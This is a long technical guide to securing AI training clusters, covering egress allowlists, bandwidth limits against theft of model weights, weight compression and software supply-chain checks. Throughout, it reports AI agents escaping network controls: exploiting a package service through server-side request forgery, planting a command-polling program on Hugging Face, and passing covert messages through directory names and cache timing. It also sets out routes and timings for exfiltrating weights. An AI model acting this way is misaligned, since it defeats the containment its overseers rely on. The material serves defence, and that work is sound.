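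Sites where anyone can publish are especially risky to include on an allowlist. Many researchers would want to include Hugging Face, because it holds thousands of public datasets. According to OpenAI's incident report, agents with internet access through OpenAI's web cache found six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May 2026. They used the tokens to create a repository there and then a small web proxy, which could have relayed requests to other sites. In July, a program that agents had planted on Hugging Face's own servers fetched its commands from a public dataset every five seconds. A firewall that checks only domains can't distinguish this traffic from a job loading training data. Copying the needed datasets to internal storage avoids the problem, but it involves some waiting and uses a lot of disk space.

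### Indirect routes through shared services

A job with no route to the internet can still get online if it can reach a service that has one. On 9 July 2026, an agent with root access to its virtual machine tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's egress block stopped it. The agent then exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the internal package service, which had an internet connection because it fetched outside packages. This technique, in which an attacker makes a server send a request that the attacker could not send directly, is called server-side request forgery.

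Administrators can look for these routes by drawing a diagram of the cluster with an arrow from each workload to every service it may contact. If the job may contact the mirror and the mirror may contact the internet, the job's true list of destinations includes the internet, whatever its network policy permits. Administrators can find the full list for any job by following the arrows from it until they reach nothing new. In large clusters, the diagram usually contains far more paths than anyone intended, because monitoring, logging and identity services connect to nearly everything.

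The safest way to close such a path is to remove the service, as OpenAI eventually did when it removed Artifactory from the container service. If researchers need the service, administrators can split it in two. One half fetches from the internet according to a list that jobs cannot change. The other half serves the jobs and has no outbound connection. An attacker who takes over the serving half can still tamper with packages but cannot use it to reach the internet.

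Shared services also connect jobs to each other. Agents at OpenAI used Artifactory to pass messages to one another. At first they didn't need to exploit a flaw, because their credentials for downloading packages also let them write files. After OpenAI restricted the service, they put messages in directory names. An egress allowlist does not prevent this, because no traffic leaves the cluster. Read-only access and a separate identity for each job would have made passing messages much harder.

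### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

OpenAI's plan of action after the incident sets the following network requirements for its research clusters:

- Workloads may contact only a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. OpenAI is also limiting the alternative paths through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links.
- High-risk or untrusted workloads get neither direct nor indirect internet access. They may use only a cached internet service, and only for specific workflows. Other research workloads may use this service to fetch live pages if someone approves the individual case.
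- Network gateways, the machines through which traffic has to leave, enforce the limits together with independent firewalls. Further controls should prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own boundary or opening a new path.
- High-risk code has two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.

The plan lists these under "Changes made", but some of the work is described as still in progress, such as outbound access, which "is being restricted". But OpenAI says technical controls already enforce the ban on internet access for high-risk workloads. In its 18 August post, OpenAI said the design is meant to prevent any single compromise of a workload or supporting service from opening a way to the internet.

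Using two layers is the right aim and a considerable improvement on the 2024 description, which mentioned a default block and an allowlist but no second layer. How much protection the second layer adds depends on how much it shares with the first. If the same administrator account can change both, or the same automated system configures both, one stolen credential or bad configuration file can let unapproved traffic through both.

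The DNS incident came a month after the August post. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, attributes it to a badly configured DNS server and reports that OpenAI paused its top training work for 11 days. One permitted service led outside, so the model did not have to break through either layer. OpenAI's stated aim was a design that tolerates any single compromise. Such a design should also have tolerated this mistake, so at least part of OpenAI's environment fell short of that aim on 20 September.

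OpenAI has since moved all training of its frontier models off the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, calls the replacement an "offline world". According to Huxiu, OpenAI saves and indexes large amounts of real web content, and the models practise searching and browsing on this copy. The physical servers sit behind firewalls and access rules that should keep working even if a model controls a whole server.

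Anthropic has disclosed less about its network, and its August post does not describe how it enforces the default block. Its rules for cybersecurity tests are more specific and, by default, allow outside connections only to the API of the model under test. Constantin reports that Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October.

### Testing that forbidden connections fail

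Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure shows why a written rule is not enough. Its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner hosted. The prompt told the models they had no internet access, but the partner had left access open by mistake, so the models did not need to break out of anything. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. After its own incidents with outside testers, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on isolation and handles requests for internet access.

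A useful test starts in a pod with the same labels, service account and node group as the real job, because a test pod with different labels may fall under different rules. The team also needs a server of its own on the internet that answers every request. If it tests against an address where nothing is listening, the connection will fail and the test will pass even with the firewall off. In this example, `canary.example.com` and `203.0.113.10` stand for that server's name and address:

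```sh
curl -m 5 https://canary.example.com/         # by name
curl -m 5 -k https://203.0.113.10/            # by address, without DNS
curl -6 -m 5 https://canary.example.com/      # over IPv6
ping -c 3 203.0.113.10                        # ICMP
dig test-8f3a.canary.example.com              # DNS forwarding
```

All of these commands should fail, and the team should run them again from a machine with internet access to confirm that the server is up. An error from the last command doesn't prove that the lookup was blocked, so the team also has to check whether the domain's own DNS server logged a lookup of `test-8f3a`. If it did, data can leave through DNS, even if the pod received no answer.

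The team should next test whether the job can misuse the approved destinations. These tests should check whether the job can upload to an approved service with a key from a different account, whether the package mirror will fetch from the team's outside server if a request contains that server's address, and whether the job can reach the telemetry collector's administrative pages. The team should repeat the tests on a schedule and after every network change, because several unrelated changes can add up to a gap over days or weeks, according to OpenAI's incident report.

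Tests from inside a pod can't show what would happen if an attacker took control of the pod's node. To test this, OpenAI built a copy of its environment and gave its agents full control of the host machine. To measure only the outer boundary, the tests assumed that the agents had already broken out of the sandbox and evaded monitoring. The agents also received source code, configuration files and documents about known flaws. In one test, an agent took the same kind of route as the Artifactory one, but through the metrics service. It used a connection that the firewall allowed to reach a blocked login function of the service, then made that function request an outside address.

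Huxiu quotes a commenter who mocked OpenAI for acting surprised after giving the agents every tool, and another who replied that a test of defences should favour the attacker. The second commenter is right, at least for this purpose. A boundary that holds only while the attacker lacks the source code is weak when the company's own models write much of that code. However, the results don't show how often a model would escape in ordinary training.

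OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, on the exercise. Constantin reports that OpenAI concluded the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and expects future models to find others.

### Allowlist or full disconnection

After OpenAI's agents got past standard network restrictions in July, security experts told the trade magazine CRN that such restrictions may no longer be enough, and that tests of the most capable models may need an environment with no outside connection (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). The agents got out through the package service. A model later got out through DNS in September, and an agent found a path through the metrics service in the October tests. These cases support the experts' view, because all three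 routes used permitted connections that a disconnected environment would not have.

OpenAI says it can't yet disconnect its infrastructure completely, because it needs outside links for metrics, logs and authentication. So its "offline" training means that the model can't browse the live web, though the machines around it keep some connections. These links probably won't always be necessary, because a company can run its own log storage and identity service inside the isolated network, as some governments do for classified systems. This is harder on rented machines, because customers manage cloud clusters over the network.

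Disconnecting a cluster can also weaken security in some ways. Software updates arrive later if someone has to carry them in by hand, so publicly known flaws, like the kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used in July, stay open for longer. Security staff may also see less. When Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine, its customers' security software could no longer monitor activity inside it. And disconnecting a cluster doesn't stop its jobs from communicating with each other. In one of OpenAI's tests, two models in separate virtual machines on the same physical server exchanged messages by changing how quickly data could be read from the processor's cache, usually after hints from the researchers.

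How much an allowlist limits research depends on the work. A training job that reads stored data and writes checkpoints is almost unaffected, but a model learning to use the web loses access to live sites, current information and anything behind a login. Stored copies of web pages can replace part of this, and because the pages stay the same between runs, researchers can compare results. Imitation websites can replace some of the rest. WebArena, an academic project that Huxiu mentions, provides a shop, a forum and other working sites that a team can run on its own machines.

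Strict isolation can speed up work by reducing the need for approvals. Permission prompts from Anthropic's coding agent fell by 84% when the company added a sandbox that blocked network access by default and limited where the agent could write files. Researchers on a well-isolated cluster might also need fewer approvals for what they run there.

Full disconnection seems worth the inconvenience for model-generated code and cybersecurity tests, with results leaving through a one-way channel that accepts only a fixed format. Large training runs can work with an allowlist that contains a handful of private destinations and no internet addresses. Researchers who need the open web for ordinary work can use a separate environment that holds no model weights.

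Operators who block a connection should also remove the tasks that depend on it. On 8 May 2026, a model at OpenAI received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, which it could not reach, though OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After searching for a long time, the model tried to make the package service fetch outside resources. Two months later, other agents used that service to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents that can't finish a task often look for a workaround.

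## Limiting how much data can leave

An egress allowlist controls where data may go, but not how much. A job that may write to an approved storage account can send it a few log lines or an entire model. A bandwidth limit restricts how fast data can be sent, even to approved destinations, so it slows a thief who has found a way to misuse one.

The limit is useful because model weights are so large. Most of what thieves take from companies, such as emails or source code, is small enough to leave unnoticed among ordinary traffic. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made a detailed case for using this difference in size. At the extreme, a developer would cap total uploads so tightly that an intruder in full control of the servers still couldn't send the weights out over the network. The post put the chance of achieving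 this relatively cheaply at about 25%. It gave 60% to the weaker claim that restricting uploads and compressing a model's output would be a useful line of defence. The writer acknowledged not being a security expert.

### How long a copy takes

The time to copy a file, in seconds, is:

(8 × size in bytes × compressed fraction) ÷ (rate per path in bits per second × number of paths)

The compressed fraction is the compressed size divided by the original size, and a path is any route out with its own limit. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical model with 2 terabytes of weights and a single path.

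| Outbound rate | Full size | Compressed to a quarter | Compressed to a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |

At 10 gigabits per second, an alert that fires after five minutes leaves 22 minutes for someone to read it, rule out a routine backup and cut the connection. Few teams could rely on responding that quickly at night. At 10 megabits per second, a team that reviews traffic totals once a week has at least two chances to notice the copy before it finishes. If the thief compresses the file to a quarter of its size or splits it across four paths at that rate, the copy takes 4.6 days and may finish before the next weekly review.

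A limit therefore gives people time to respond, but doesn't detect anything by itself. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 blog post, predicts that with limits, a theft that would have ended before anyone could react will instead take days or weeks. Monitoring and response then have to delay it further, ideally to about two years, by which time newer models would have made the stolen one much less interesting.

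Administrators can also use the formula to choose a limit. Suppose they want stealing these weights to take at least 30 days, even if the thief compresses them to a tenth of their size. All paths together must then carry no more than about 0.6 megabits per second, or 6.7 gigabytes a day.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

In May 2025, Anthropic had preliminary bandwidth controls. When unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, its security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic described these controls as more experimental than its other new measures, most of which were already established practice elsewhere. Its engineers first had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and why, and the company reported that this work improved its detection and response.

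Anthropic aimed to make undetected theft very difficult, even for thieves who had already compromised much of its other security. It also saw the controls as preparation for possibly moving weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed bandwidth controls first among its notable protections for weights and no longer called them preliminary. It said they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights "more time-consuming and detectable". This claim is more modest than the 2025 goal, and Anthropic did not say whether it had reached it.

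OpenAI mentioned volumetric and exfiltration detection in 2026. Volumetric detection raises an alarm when an unusual amount of data moves, while a bandwidth limit caps the amount even when no one is monitoring the traffic.

Neither company has published a specific limit. Anthropic's description would fit a cap of 1 gigabit per second, which would give its security team hours to stop a theft, or a cap of 1 megabit per second, which would give it months.

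### How far weights compress

Limiting outbound data protects the weights less if a thief can compress them first. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, commonly to a half or even a quarter of the original size, but those models have to work immediately and run fast. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. They tested how much smaller the file could then be.

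A model with 1.5 billion parameters fell only from 56.5% to 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after it was compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained. The reported compression is 16-fold, but measured from the usual 16 bits per parameter it is nearer 14-fold. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at about a fifth of its size, and to 48.5% at about a tenth. The larger model received only a twentieth as much retraining, so a thief who retrained it for longer might recover more of its performance.

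Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might compress 160-fold, which would cut the 18.5 days in the table to under three hours. They based this figure on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not run full evaluations, so their work doesn't show whether the compressed model would still be useful. Defenders should probably plan for 16-fold compression and leave some margin, since the evidence for 160-fold is thin but compression methods tend to improve.

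The same researchers estimated how long a thief would need to steal a 1.8-trillion-parameter model by hiding its weights in answers to fake customers. If 200,000 accounts each received ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of that output carried stolen data, the theft would take about 16 years by their figures, or six months if the weights were compressed 32-fold. If the defender had a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, the thief would have about a 0.2% chance of getting the full weights out and an 83% chance with the compressed weights. If each account also received an image and half an hour of audio every day, stealing the compressed weights would take less than five hours.

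These estimates depend on nobody noticing 200,000 fake accounts. They also assume that the daily chance of detection does not rise with the amount stolen, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The estimates still show why a cluster that sends audio or video to customers needs stronger protection than a bandwidth limit alone.

Making the weights harder to compress helps little. When the researchers retrained a model for this purpose, the compressed file grew by only 3% to 10%. They had more success with marks hidden in the weights to record where and when a copy was held. The marks survived ordinary retraining, but the researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove them. Such marks can help a company trace a theft but do not slow it down.

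### How low a limit can go

A limit can't be lower than the traffic the cluster needs to send, which may be a lot if the cluster serves customers. The blog post on text compression roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. If the limit were just high enough for that text, a thief who took over all of the traffic could steal the model in one day.

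Compressing outgoing text allows a lower limit on how much data can leave. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict the text, so that the sender transmits only what the model gets wrong. This reduced chat text to 18% of its size, and to 9% with small add-on models trained for particular topics. By the post's estimate, the thief would then need ten days instead of one. Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic, though that doesn't mean Anthropic uses the method.

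Rinberg and colleagues also tested a scheme that sends only ten bits per problem out of the protected area. A small model outside attempts the problem, and a large model inside answers ten yes-or-no questions about the attempt. On easier tests, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that only a stronger model had solved before, but most of this gain also appeared when the small model answered its own questions. On harder tests, it solved 7% to 38% of such problems. The post describes the scheme as not ready for production.

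Administrators can set a much lower limit on outbound data for a training cluster than for a serving cluster, because a training cluster doesn't serve customers and, apart from checkpoint copies, mainly needs to send out measurements, logs and test results. Researchers who want to inspect large outputs can do so on machines inside the same boundary.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach furthest. The draft proposes requirements for the highest of RAND's five security levels, intended for 2028 or 2029, and does not describe current practice. Machines that use the weights directly would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and behind a physical bandwidth limit. The standard's *Prevent Exfiltration* control recommends removing a model's intermediate reasoning and combining results before they cross the boundary. It also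 requires alternative protection if the outputs are not much smaller than the model.

### Where to measure and when to block

The easiest place to limit traffic is the node. *SNAS* (2026) describes a per-node limit in the sandboxes where the data company Snowflake runs customers' code. A small program in the node's kernel gives every packet an earliest departure time and holds it until then. Snowflake wanted to prevent one job from using up the connection, and the limit does that, but it is weak protection against theft because an attacker with root on the node can remove the program.

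A limit meant to stop theft is better placed at a gateway outside the nodes. The gateway should count all outbound traffic, including traffic to approved destinations and over private links. The strongest limit is a cable or network device that can't physically carry more than the permitted rate. Redwood Research suggested splitting the light in the outgoing fibre so that several independent meters, ideally from different manufacturers, could count the same data.

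**Limits per job and per cluster.** A limit per job helps administrators find the job responsible for unusual traffic, but it doesn't limit the total. An attacker who controls many machines can send a small piece of the weights from each. If each of 1,000 pods may send 10 megabits per second, together they can send 10 gigabits per second, which is enough to copy the model out in 27 minutes. The cluster therefore needs a limit on its total traffic, and the company needs one across all clusters that hold the same model.

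Legitimate traffic comes in bursts. A token bucket allows for this by giving the cluster a data allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. With a maximum of 50 gigabytes and a refill rate of 1 megabit per second, researchers could send a large set of results at once, but a thief would still need about six months to take 2 terabytes.

An alert when outbound data exceeds its allowance doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but somebody has to act on it before the copy finishes. A hard block works at any hour without anyone having to respond, but an attacker, or a researcher with a badly written script, can use up the allowance and cut off everyone's logs and measurements. Reserving a small part of the allowance for security logs prevents the worst of this.

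Most teams should use both an alert and a block, with the alert set well below the block. Suppose the alert fires at 20 gigabytes a day and the block at 50. A thief who sends 19 gigabytes a day triggers neither, and can remove a model compressed to a quarter of its size, about 500 gigabytes, in about 26 days. An additional alert at 200 gigabytes a month would fire on the eleventh day.

*Prevent Exfiltration* also calls for regular exfiltration tests. A team can send a large file of random data, which does not compress, along each approved route and check how much arrives before an alert fires or the traffic stops. It should then repeat the test from many pods at once and at a rate just below the alert threshold.

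### Checkpoint copies and model releases

Some legitimate transfers are as large as a theft of the model's weights. Suppose a training job saves a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour and copies each one to a second site as a backup. The link must carry about 31 gigabits per second, which is fast enough to move the 2 terabytes of weights in less than nine minutes. If administrators exempt this link from the limit and add no other controls, a thief could use it to copy the weights out.

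The replication link should therefore be a separate private connection between two fixed endpoints, with its own allowance. A dedicated service should make the copies, so that training jobs have no control over what is sent or where. Because the size and schedule of the checkpoints are known, the service can compare the amount sent with the amount expected. Copying one checkpoint a day instead of every one would reduce the average rate to 1.3 gigabits per second, but up to a day's training would be lost if the first site failed.

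Releasing a model means copying its weights to the clusters that serve customers. This happens rarely enough for people to approve each transfer. The approval should specify the file, the destination and the number of bytes, and any increase in the outbound data limit should end when the transfer does. The receiving cluster must have comparable protection, because a thief will prefer whichever copy is easier to take.

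Thiergart and colleagues would require encrypted physical media for any transfer above an enclave's limit. Carrying drives between buildings is tolerable for an occasional release, but it may rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates continually. The researchers offer one speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning in which sites exchange updates by physical media once a day, and list the problem as an open question.

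### Keeping weights in approved storage

A bandwidth limit at the cluster's gateway can miss copies made inside the cloud. Cloud storage services can copy a file directly from one account to another over the provider's own network. Someone with the right credentials can therefore copy the model weights by sending a small request, and the weights never pass through the gateway.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it uses its cloud provider's policy system to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. RAND similarly recommends keeping weights on secure servers rather than local devices and isolating their storage from external access.

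In practice, administrators list the storage accounts that may hold weights and block every identity that can read weights from writing anywhere else. The policy should also block public links, disk snapshots shared with other customers, and automatic replication to unlisted accounts. It should apply to the whole organisation, so that the administrator of a single project can't remove it. The team can test it by trying to copy a harmless file from a weight storage account to an account outside the company, using each method the provider offers.

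These policies check identities and locations but usually not file contents. If a program is allowed to read weights and write to a general-purpose folder, someone can use it to save the weights there under another name, and then take them out using a less restricted identity. Administrators need to find such folders before relying on these policies.

### What a limit does not protect

At 10 megabits per second, a 14-kilobyte training recipe takes about a hundredth of a second to send, and passwords and keys are even smaller. Some weights are small too. An adapter, a set of extra weights that specialises an existing model, often takes up 10 to 200 megabytes. The post on text compression estimates that a team of about 20 people produces 0.7 gigabytes of outbound traffic a day. A limit just high enough for this traffic would let an adapter out in 20 minutes to 8 hours.

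A network limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since 2 terabytes fit on a thumb-sized drive. Redwood Research proposed a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and staff work only in groups. That would be expensive, but an attacker who has to send someone into the building takes a much greater risk than one working from another country.

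An intruder who controls the cluster may not need to remove the weights, because they can run the model there without the company's monitoring and send out only the answers. Redwood Research considered this probably much less harmful than a full theft, though still able to cause huge problems. The company can end this misuse by finding the intruder, but it can't get back a stolen copy of the weights.

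## Verifying dependencies and builds

Besides limiting outbound traffic, developers have to check the software that enters a training cluster, because a malicious package in a container image runs with the job's access to data, checkpoints and credentials.

Suppose Alice, the researcher from the earlier examples, speeds up the program that feeds data to a training run. On a well-protected cluster, her change passes six checks on its way from her laptop to a running container.

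| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and reviewed source | Someone with Alice's signing key made the change, and a second person approved it | A stolen key, a careless reviewer, a well-hidden flaw |
| Dependencies pinned by hash | The outside packages are the same files the team recorded earlier | Whether those files were harmless in the first place |
| Package mirror | The files came in through the company's own intake | Malware that the intake missed; tampering by anyone who can write to the mirror |
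| Isolated build | Neither the internet nor another build interfered with this one | Malicious source or packages; a compromised build system |
| Signed provenance | Which build system made the image, and from which source | Whether the source was honest |
| Admission check | The image has the required signature and provenance | Code that the job loads after it starts |

### Signed and reviewed source code

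Alice saves her change as a commit, a recorded version of the code. Git, the most common software for this, lets people put any name they like on a commit. A signature ties the commit to Alice's private key, so someone who steals only her repository password can't submit code as Alice. Malware on her laptop can still do this if the key can sign without her approval, so it's better to use a hardware key that needs a touch for each signature.

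A second person must then approve the change before the repository merges it into the main version. The approval should lapse if Alice adds anything afterwards, because otherwise she could get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful one. For sensitive files, such as build scripts and network rules, the approver should belong to the team that owns them.

Anthropic described rules of this kind in May 2025 for the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. It made signed commits mandatory there, required extra reviews for some changes and assigned critical parts of the code to designated teams. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to speed up the second review when someone makes a small edit to an approved change. Fatigue doesn't affect a model's reviews, but if Claude also wrote the code, it may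 miss its own mistakes, so a person should still read any change to the build system or the admission policies.

As of 2024, OpenAI required several people to approve infrastructure code before it could be merged into the branch the company deploys from. OpenAI also restricted access to its build workers, the machines that run builds and tests. Both companies' descriptions cover infrastructure, and neither includes the rules for researchers' experimental code, which changes much faster.

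### Packages fixed by hash

A training program may use a few dozen outside packages directly, and those bring in others, so an image can easily contain several hundred. The team should list all of them in a lock file, with an exact version and a hash for each. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing a single byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. An entry looks like this, with the hash shortened:

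```
examplelib==3.2.0 \
    --hash=sha256:5f0c9b...
```

The build then installs packages with a command such as:

```sh
pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: \
  --index-url https://mirror.internal/simple -r requirements.lock
```

With `--require-hashes`, pip refuses any package that has no recorded hash, including indirect dependencies. The `--only-binary` option refuses packages that need building during installation, since building them runs their own code and may fetch tools that the lock file doesn't cover. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public Python package index, warns that the popular command `pip freeze` doesn't produce a proper lock file because it records versions but no hashes.

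Teams should also pin outside inputs other than packages. They should pin the base image that the build starts from by its digest, which is a hash of the image, and borrowed build steps by commit. People often use tags for both, but a tag's owner can move it to different code at any time. Teams should pin downloaded model files by hash too. Some of these files use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads the file, so teams should preferably convert them to a format that holds only numbers, such as safetensors.

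If somebody records the hash of a malicious release in the lock file, pinning ensures that every build gets the malware. Pinning therefore concentrates the risk in updates to the file, and reviewers should treat each update as seriously as new code, checking who published the version, when, and what changed.

Anthropic lists dependency scanning and package verification among its controls. Scanners mostly compare packages with lists of known flaws and malware, so they are poor at finding an attack that began an hour ago.

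### An isolated build and its signed record

Once a reviewer has approved Alice's change, the build system starts a fresh virtual machine, copies in the approved source, installs the packages from the mirror and assembles the image. The machine should have no route to the internet and no secrets except its own short-lived identity. The build system deletes the machine afterwards.

Build caches are a common weakness. Builds are slow, so teams save and reuse intermediate results. If tests of unreviewed changes can write to the cache that release builds read, an attacker can alter a release without passing review. Release builds should have a cache that only release builds can write to.

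The build system then writes a provenance record, a statement of what it built and from which inputs. Simplified, it might look like this:

```yaml
image:      registry.internal/trainer@sha256:4be1...
source:     git.internal/research/trainer
commit:     7c9e02...
builder:    build.internal/isolated
inputs:
- base-image@sha256:a210...
- requirements.lock@sha256:77d4...
```

The build system signs the record with a key that the build steps cannot access. Because the record contains the image's digest, nobody can change the image later and still use the record. If Alice's commit contained a backdoor, the signature would still be valid, so the record would not keep the backdoor out. But it would correctly link the image to that commit, which gives investigators the commit's author and reviewer.

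### The SLSA levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa") is a public framework that grades how well a build resists tampering. The current version of SLSA, 1.2, has separate tracks for builds and for source code. According to SLSA's *Build* page, the build track has four levels:

| Build level | Requirement | What it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
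| 0 | None | Nothing | Anything |
| 1 | A provenance record | Mistakes, such as a release from a commit that isn't in the main repository | Anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build | Tampering during the build |
| 3 | The platform also keeps builds apart and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Tampering during the build by insiders, by other users or with stolen credentials | Malicious source or packages; a serious flaw in the platform |

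In the attack on Codecov, a company that sells code-testing tools, the attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file in the storage from which customers downloaded the program. SLSA level 2 provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the normal build. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders compromised the build platform and added malicious code during each build, so a signature from that platform would not have helped. SLSA's higher build levels make such a compromise harder but can't rule it out.

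SLSA's source track covers what happens before the build. Its first level requires version control, the second adds a reliable history and provenance for each revision, the third adds continuous enforcement of the repository's rules, and the fourth requires review by a second person. Such a review could have caught the attack in SLSA's example of SushiSwap, where a contractor with access to the repository added code that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor.

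Each SLSA level applies to one piece of software, not to the packages inside it, so a level 3 image can contain 300 packages that their authors built on their own laptops. SLSA also doesn't address code quality or producers who publish malware on purpose. A draft build environment track aims to let people detect tampering with the build machine's core components.

Anthropic reports a secure build pipeline with signature verification, "using the SLSA framework", but does not say which level it meets. The level matters because the record of how software was built is trivial to forge at level 1, while forging it at level 3 takes an exploit beyond most attackers. Before version 1.0, the framework had a single scale from 1 to 4, so "SLSA 4" in an older document does not mean a build level above 3.

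### Refusing images without provenance

The signed record protects the cluster only if something checks it. When Alice submits a job, an admission policy should look up the provenance for every image in the job and reject the job unless:

- the signature comes from the company's build system;
- the source is an approved repository and branch;
- the job names the image by digest and not by a tag, which someone could move after the check;
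- the image comes from the internal registry.

The last rule needs stating separately because a policy that verifies images from the internal registry may not check images from anywhere else. The check must also cover helper containers and the temporary containers that engineers attach to a running pod for debugging.

Some teams skip signatures and trust everything in the registry because only the build system is supposed to have permission to upload to it. SLSA advises against this because such permissions are almost impossible to configure correctly and keep correct. A single forgotten account with upload rights would let someone bypass the build system.

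Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes an admission check in detail. Borg schedules jobs on Google's internal clusters, and SLSA grew partly out of this check. When someone submits a job, Borg verifies that the code and configuration meet the policy for the service identity the job will use. If they don't, Borg refuses to start the job, even for an employee who is otherwise allowed to submit it. By default, Google must be able to trace the image to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The source must come from a specified place in the company's repository, and the configuration, including command-line settings, must also be reviewed. Training clusters need configuration review too, because changing a single setting can point a job at different data without altering any code.

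An admission check runs only when a job starts, and a training run may last for months. Google therefore rechecks running jobs at least once a day and alerts the owner if a job no longer meets its policy. In an emergency, engineers can bypass the check with a written justification, and the bypass alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service.

Two exceptions limit what Google's account shows about training. Google writes that human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine learning code, and that it uses alternative controls for that work, but it doesn't describe them. It also says it often doesn't have the same review controls for every change that outside developers make to the open-source code it uses. The document is good evidence that Google checks the services handling its users' data, but weaker evidence about its experiments with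 new models.

Google attaches the policy to an identity, an approach worth copying. A training cluster can require full provenance for any job whose service account can read model weights, while letting researchers test unreviewed code under accounts without that access. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) recommends starting with one rule, that all production code must have a signature from the automated build system.

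The main gap in verification on a research cluster is code that a job loads after it starts. Many researchers keep their programs on a shared drive so they can edit a line and rerun without building a new image. The admission check then approves an image that contains little more than Python, and the job runs whatever is on the drive. Jobs with access to model weights should get a read-only copy of a specific reviewed commit and should be unable to install packages at startup.

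When the check rejects a job, the researcher needs to know why. Block, a payments company that built image verification into its existing Kubernetes admission system, wanted to distinguish real policy violations from temporary failures in the services the check relies on. If people can't tell the two apart, they learn to assume that every rejection is an outage and ask for an exemption.

Administrators can test the check by trying to start three harmless images: one built by hand, one that the real build system made from an unapproved branch, and one with a single file changed after signing. The API server should refuse all three. Administrators should then disconnect the verification service and submit a valid image to see whether the cluster refuses unverified jobs or admits them without warning.

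### Reproducible builds

All of this still requires trust in the build system, which reproducible builds offer a way to check. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source, tools and settings gets a byte-for-byte identical file. A company can then build an image on two separate systems, under different administrators, and compare the hashes. An attacker who adds code during the build has to compromise both systems in the same way to keep the hashes identical. SLSA also accepts level 2 provenance that a platform produces afterward through such a rebuild.

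Most builds are not reproducible at first. Tools write the current time into files, pack files in whatever order the disk returns them, or include the name of a temporary folder. Engineers can fix most of these differences with settings, such as the `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` variable, which gives many tools a fixed date. Code for accelerators can be harder to reproduce because some libraries time several versions of a calculation on the machine and keep the fastest, so two machines may select different versions. The team then has to save the choice and use it in both builds.

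Identical hashes don't mean the software is safe. Both systems will produce the same malicious image if the lock file includes a malicious package or if they use the same tampered compiler.

Developers can't check model weights this way at a reasonable cost. Repeating a large training run costs about as much as the original, and small differences in the order accelerators add numbers usually lead to different weights. The next best option is to keep a signed record for each checkpoint of its image digest, data version and settings. If someone later finds a planted behaviour in the model, the record shows which code and data to examine.

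The build tools, the admission checker and the checkpoint storage service are good candidates for reproducible builds, because they change slowly and an attacker who altered one of them could bypass many other controls. Making every research image reproducible would take more work than it is worth.

### A malicious release, under four arrangements

Suppose an attacker steals the publishing token for `examplelib`, a popular library that Alice's program uses. At 10:00 on a Tuesday, the attacker uploads version 3.2.1, which works as before but also collects credentials from any machine that installs it. PyPI blocks the version after 2 hours and 32 minutes, the time PyPI took in a real attack on the library LiteLLM in March 2026.

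If Alice's team uses floating versions, its requirements file contains a line like `examplelib>=3.0` and each build takes the newest release. A team that builds one image a day at a random time has an 11% chance of getting the malicious version. A cluster with 40 builds a day would put it into about four images. Blocking the version on PyPI doesn't remove it from those images, and jobs will keep running them. An ordinary package mirror saves a copy of each file it fetches, so it may go on serving 3.2.1 after PyPI has blocked it.

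With pinned hashes, every build continues to install 3.2.0, and the attack has no effect until somebody updates the lock file. Many teams use a bot that detects the new release within an hour, proposes an update and starts the tests, which install 3.2.1 and run the malware before any person has looked at it. Tests of proposed updates should therefore run in a sandbox with no secrets and no internet access. A team that updates its lock file once a week, at a fixed time, has only a 1.5% chance of updating while the malicious version is available.

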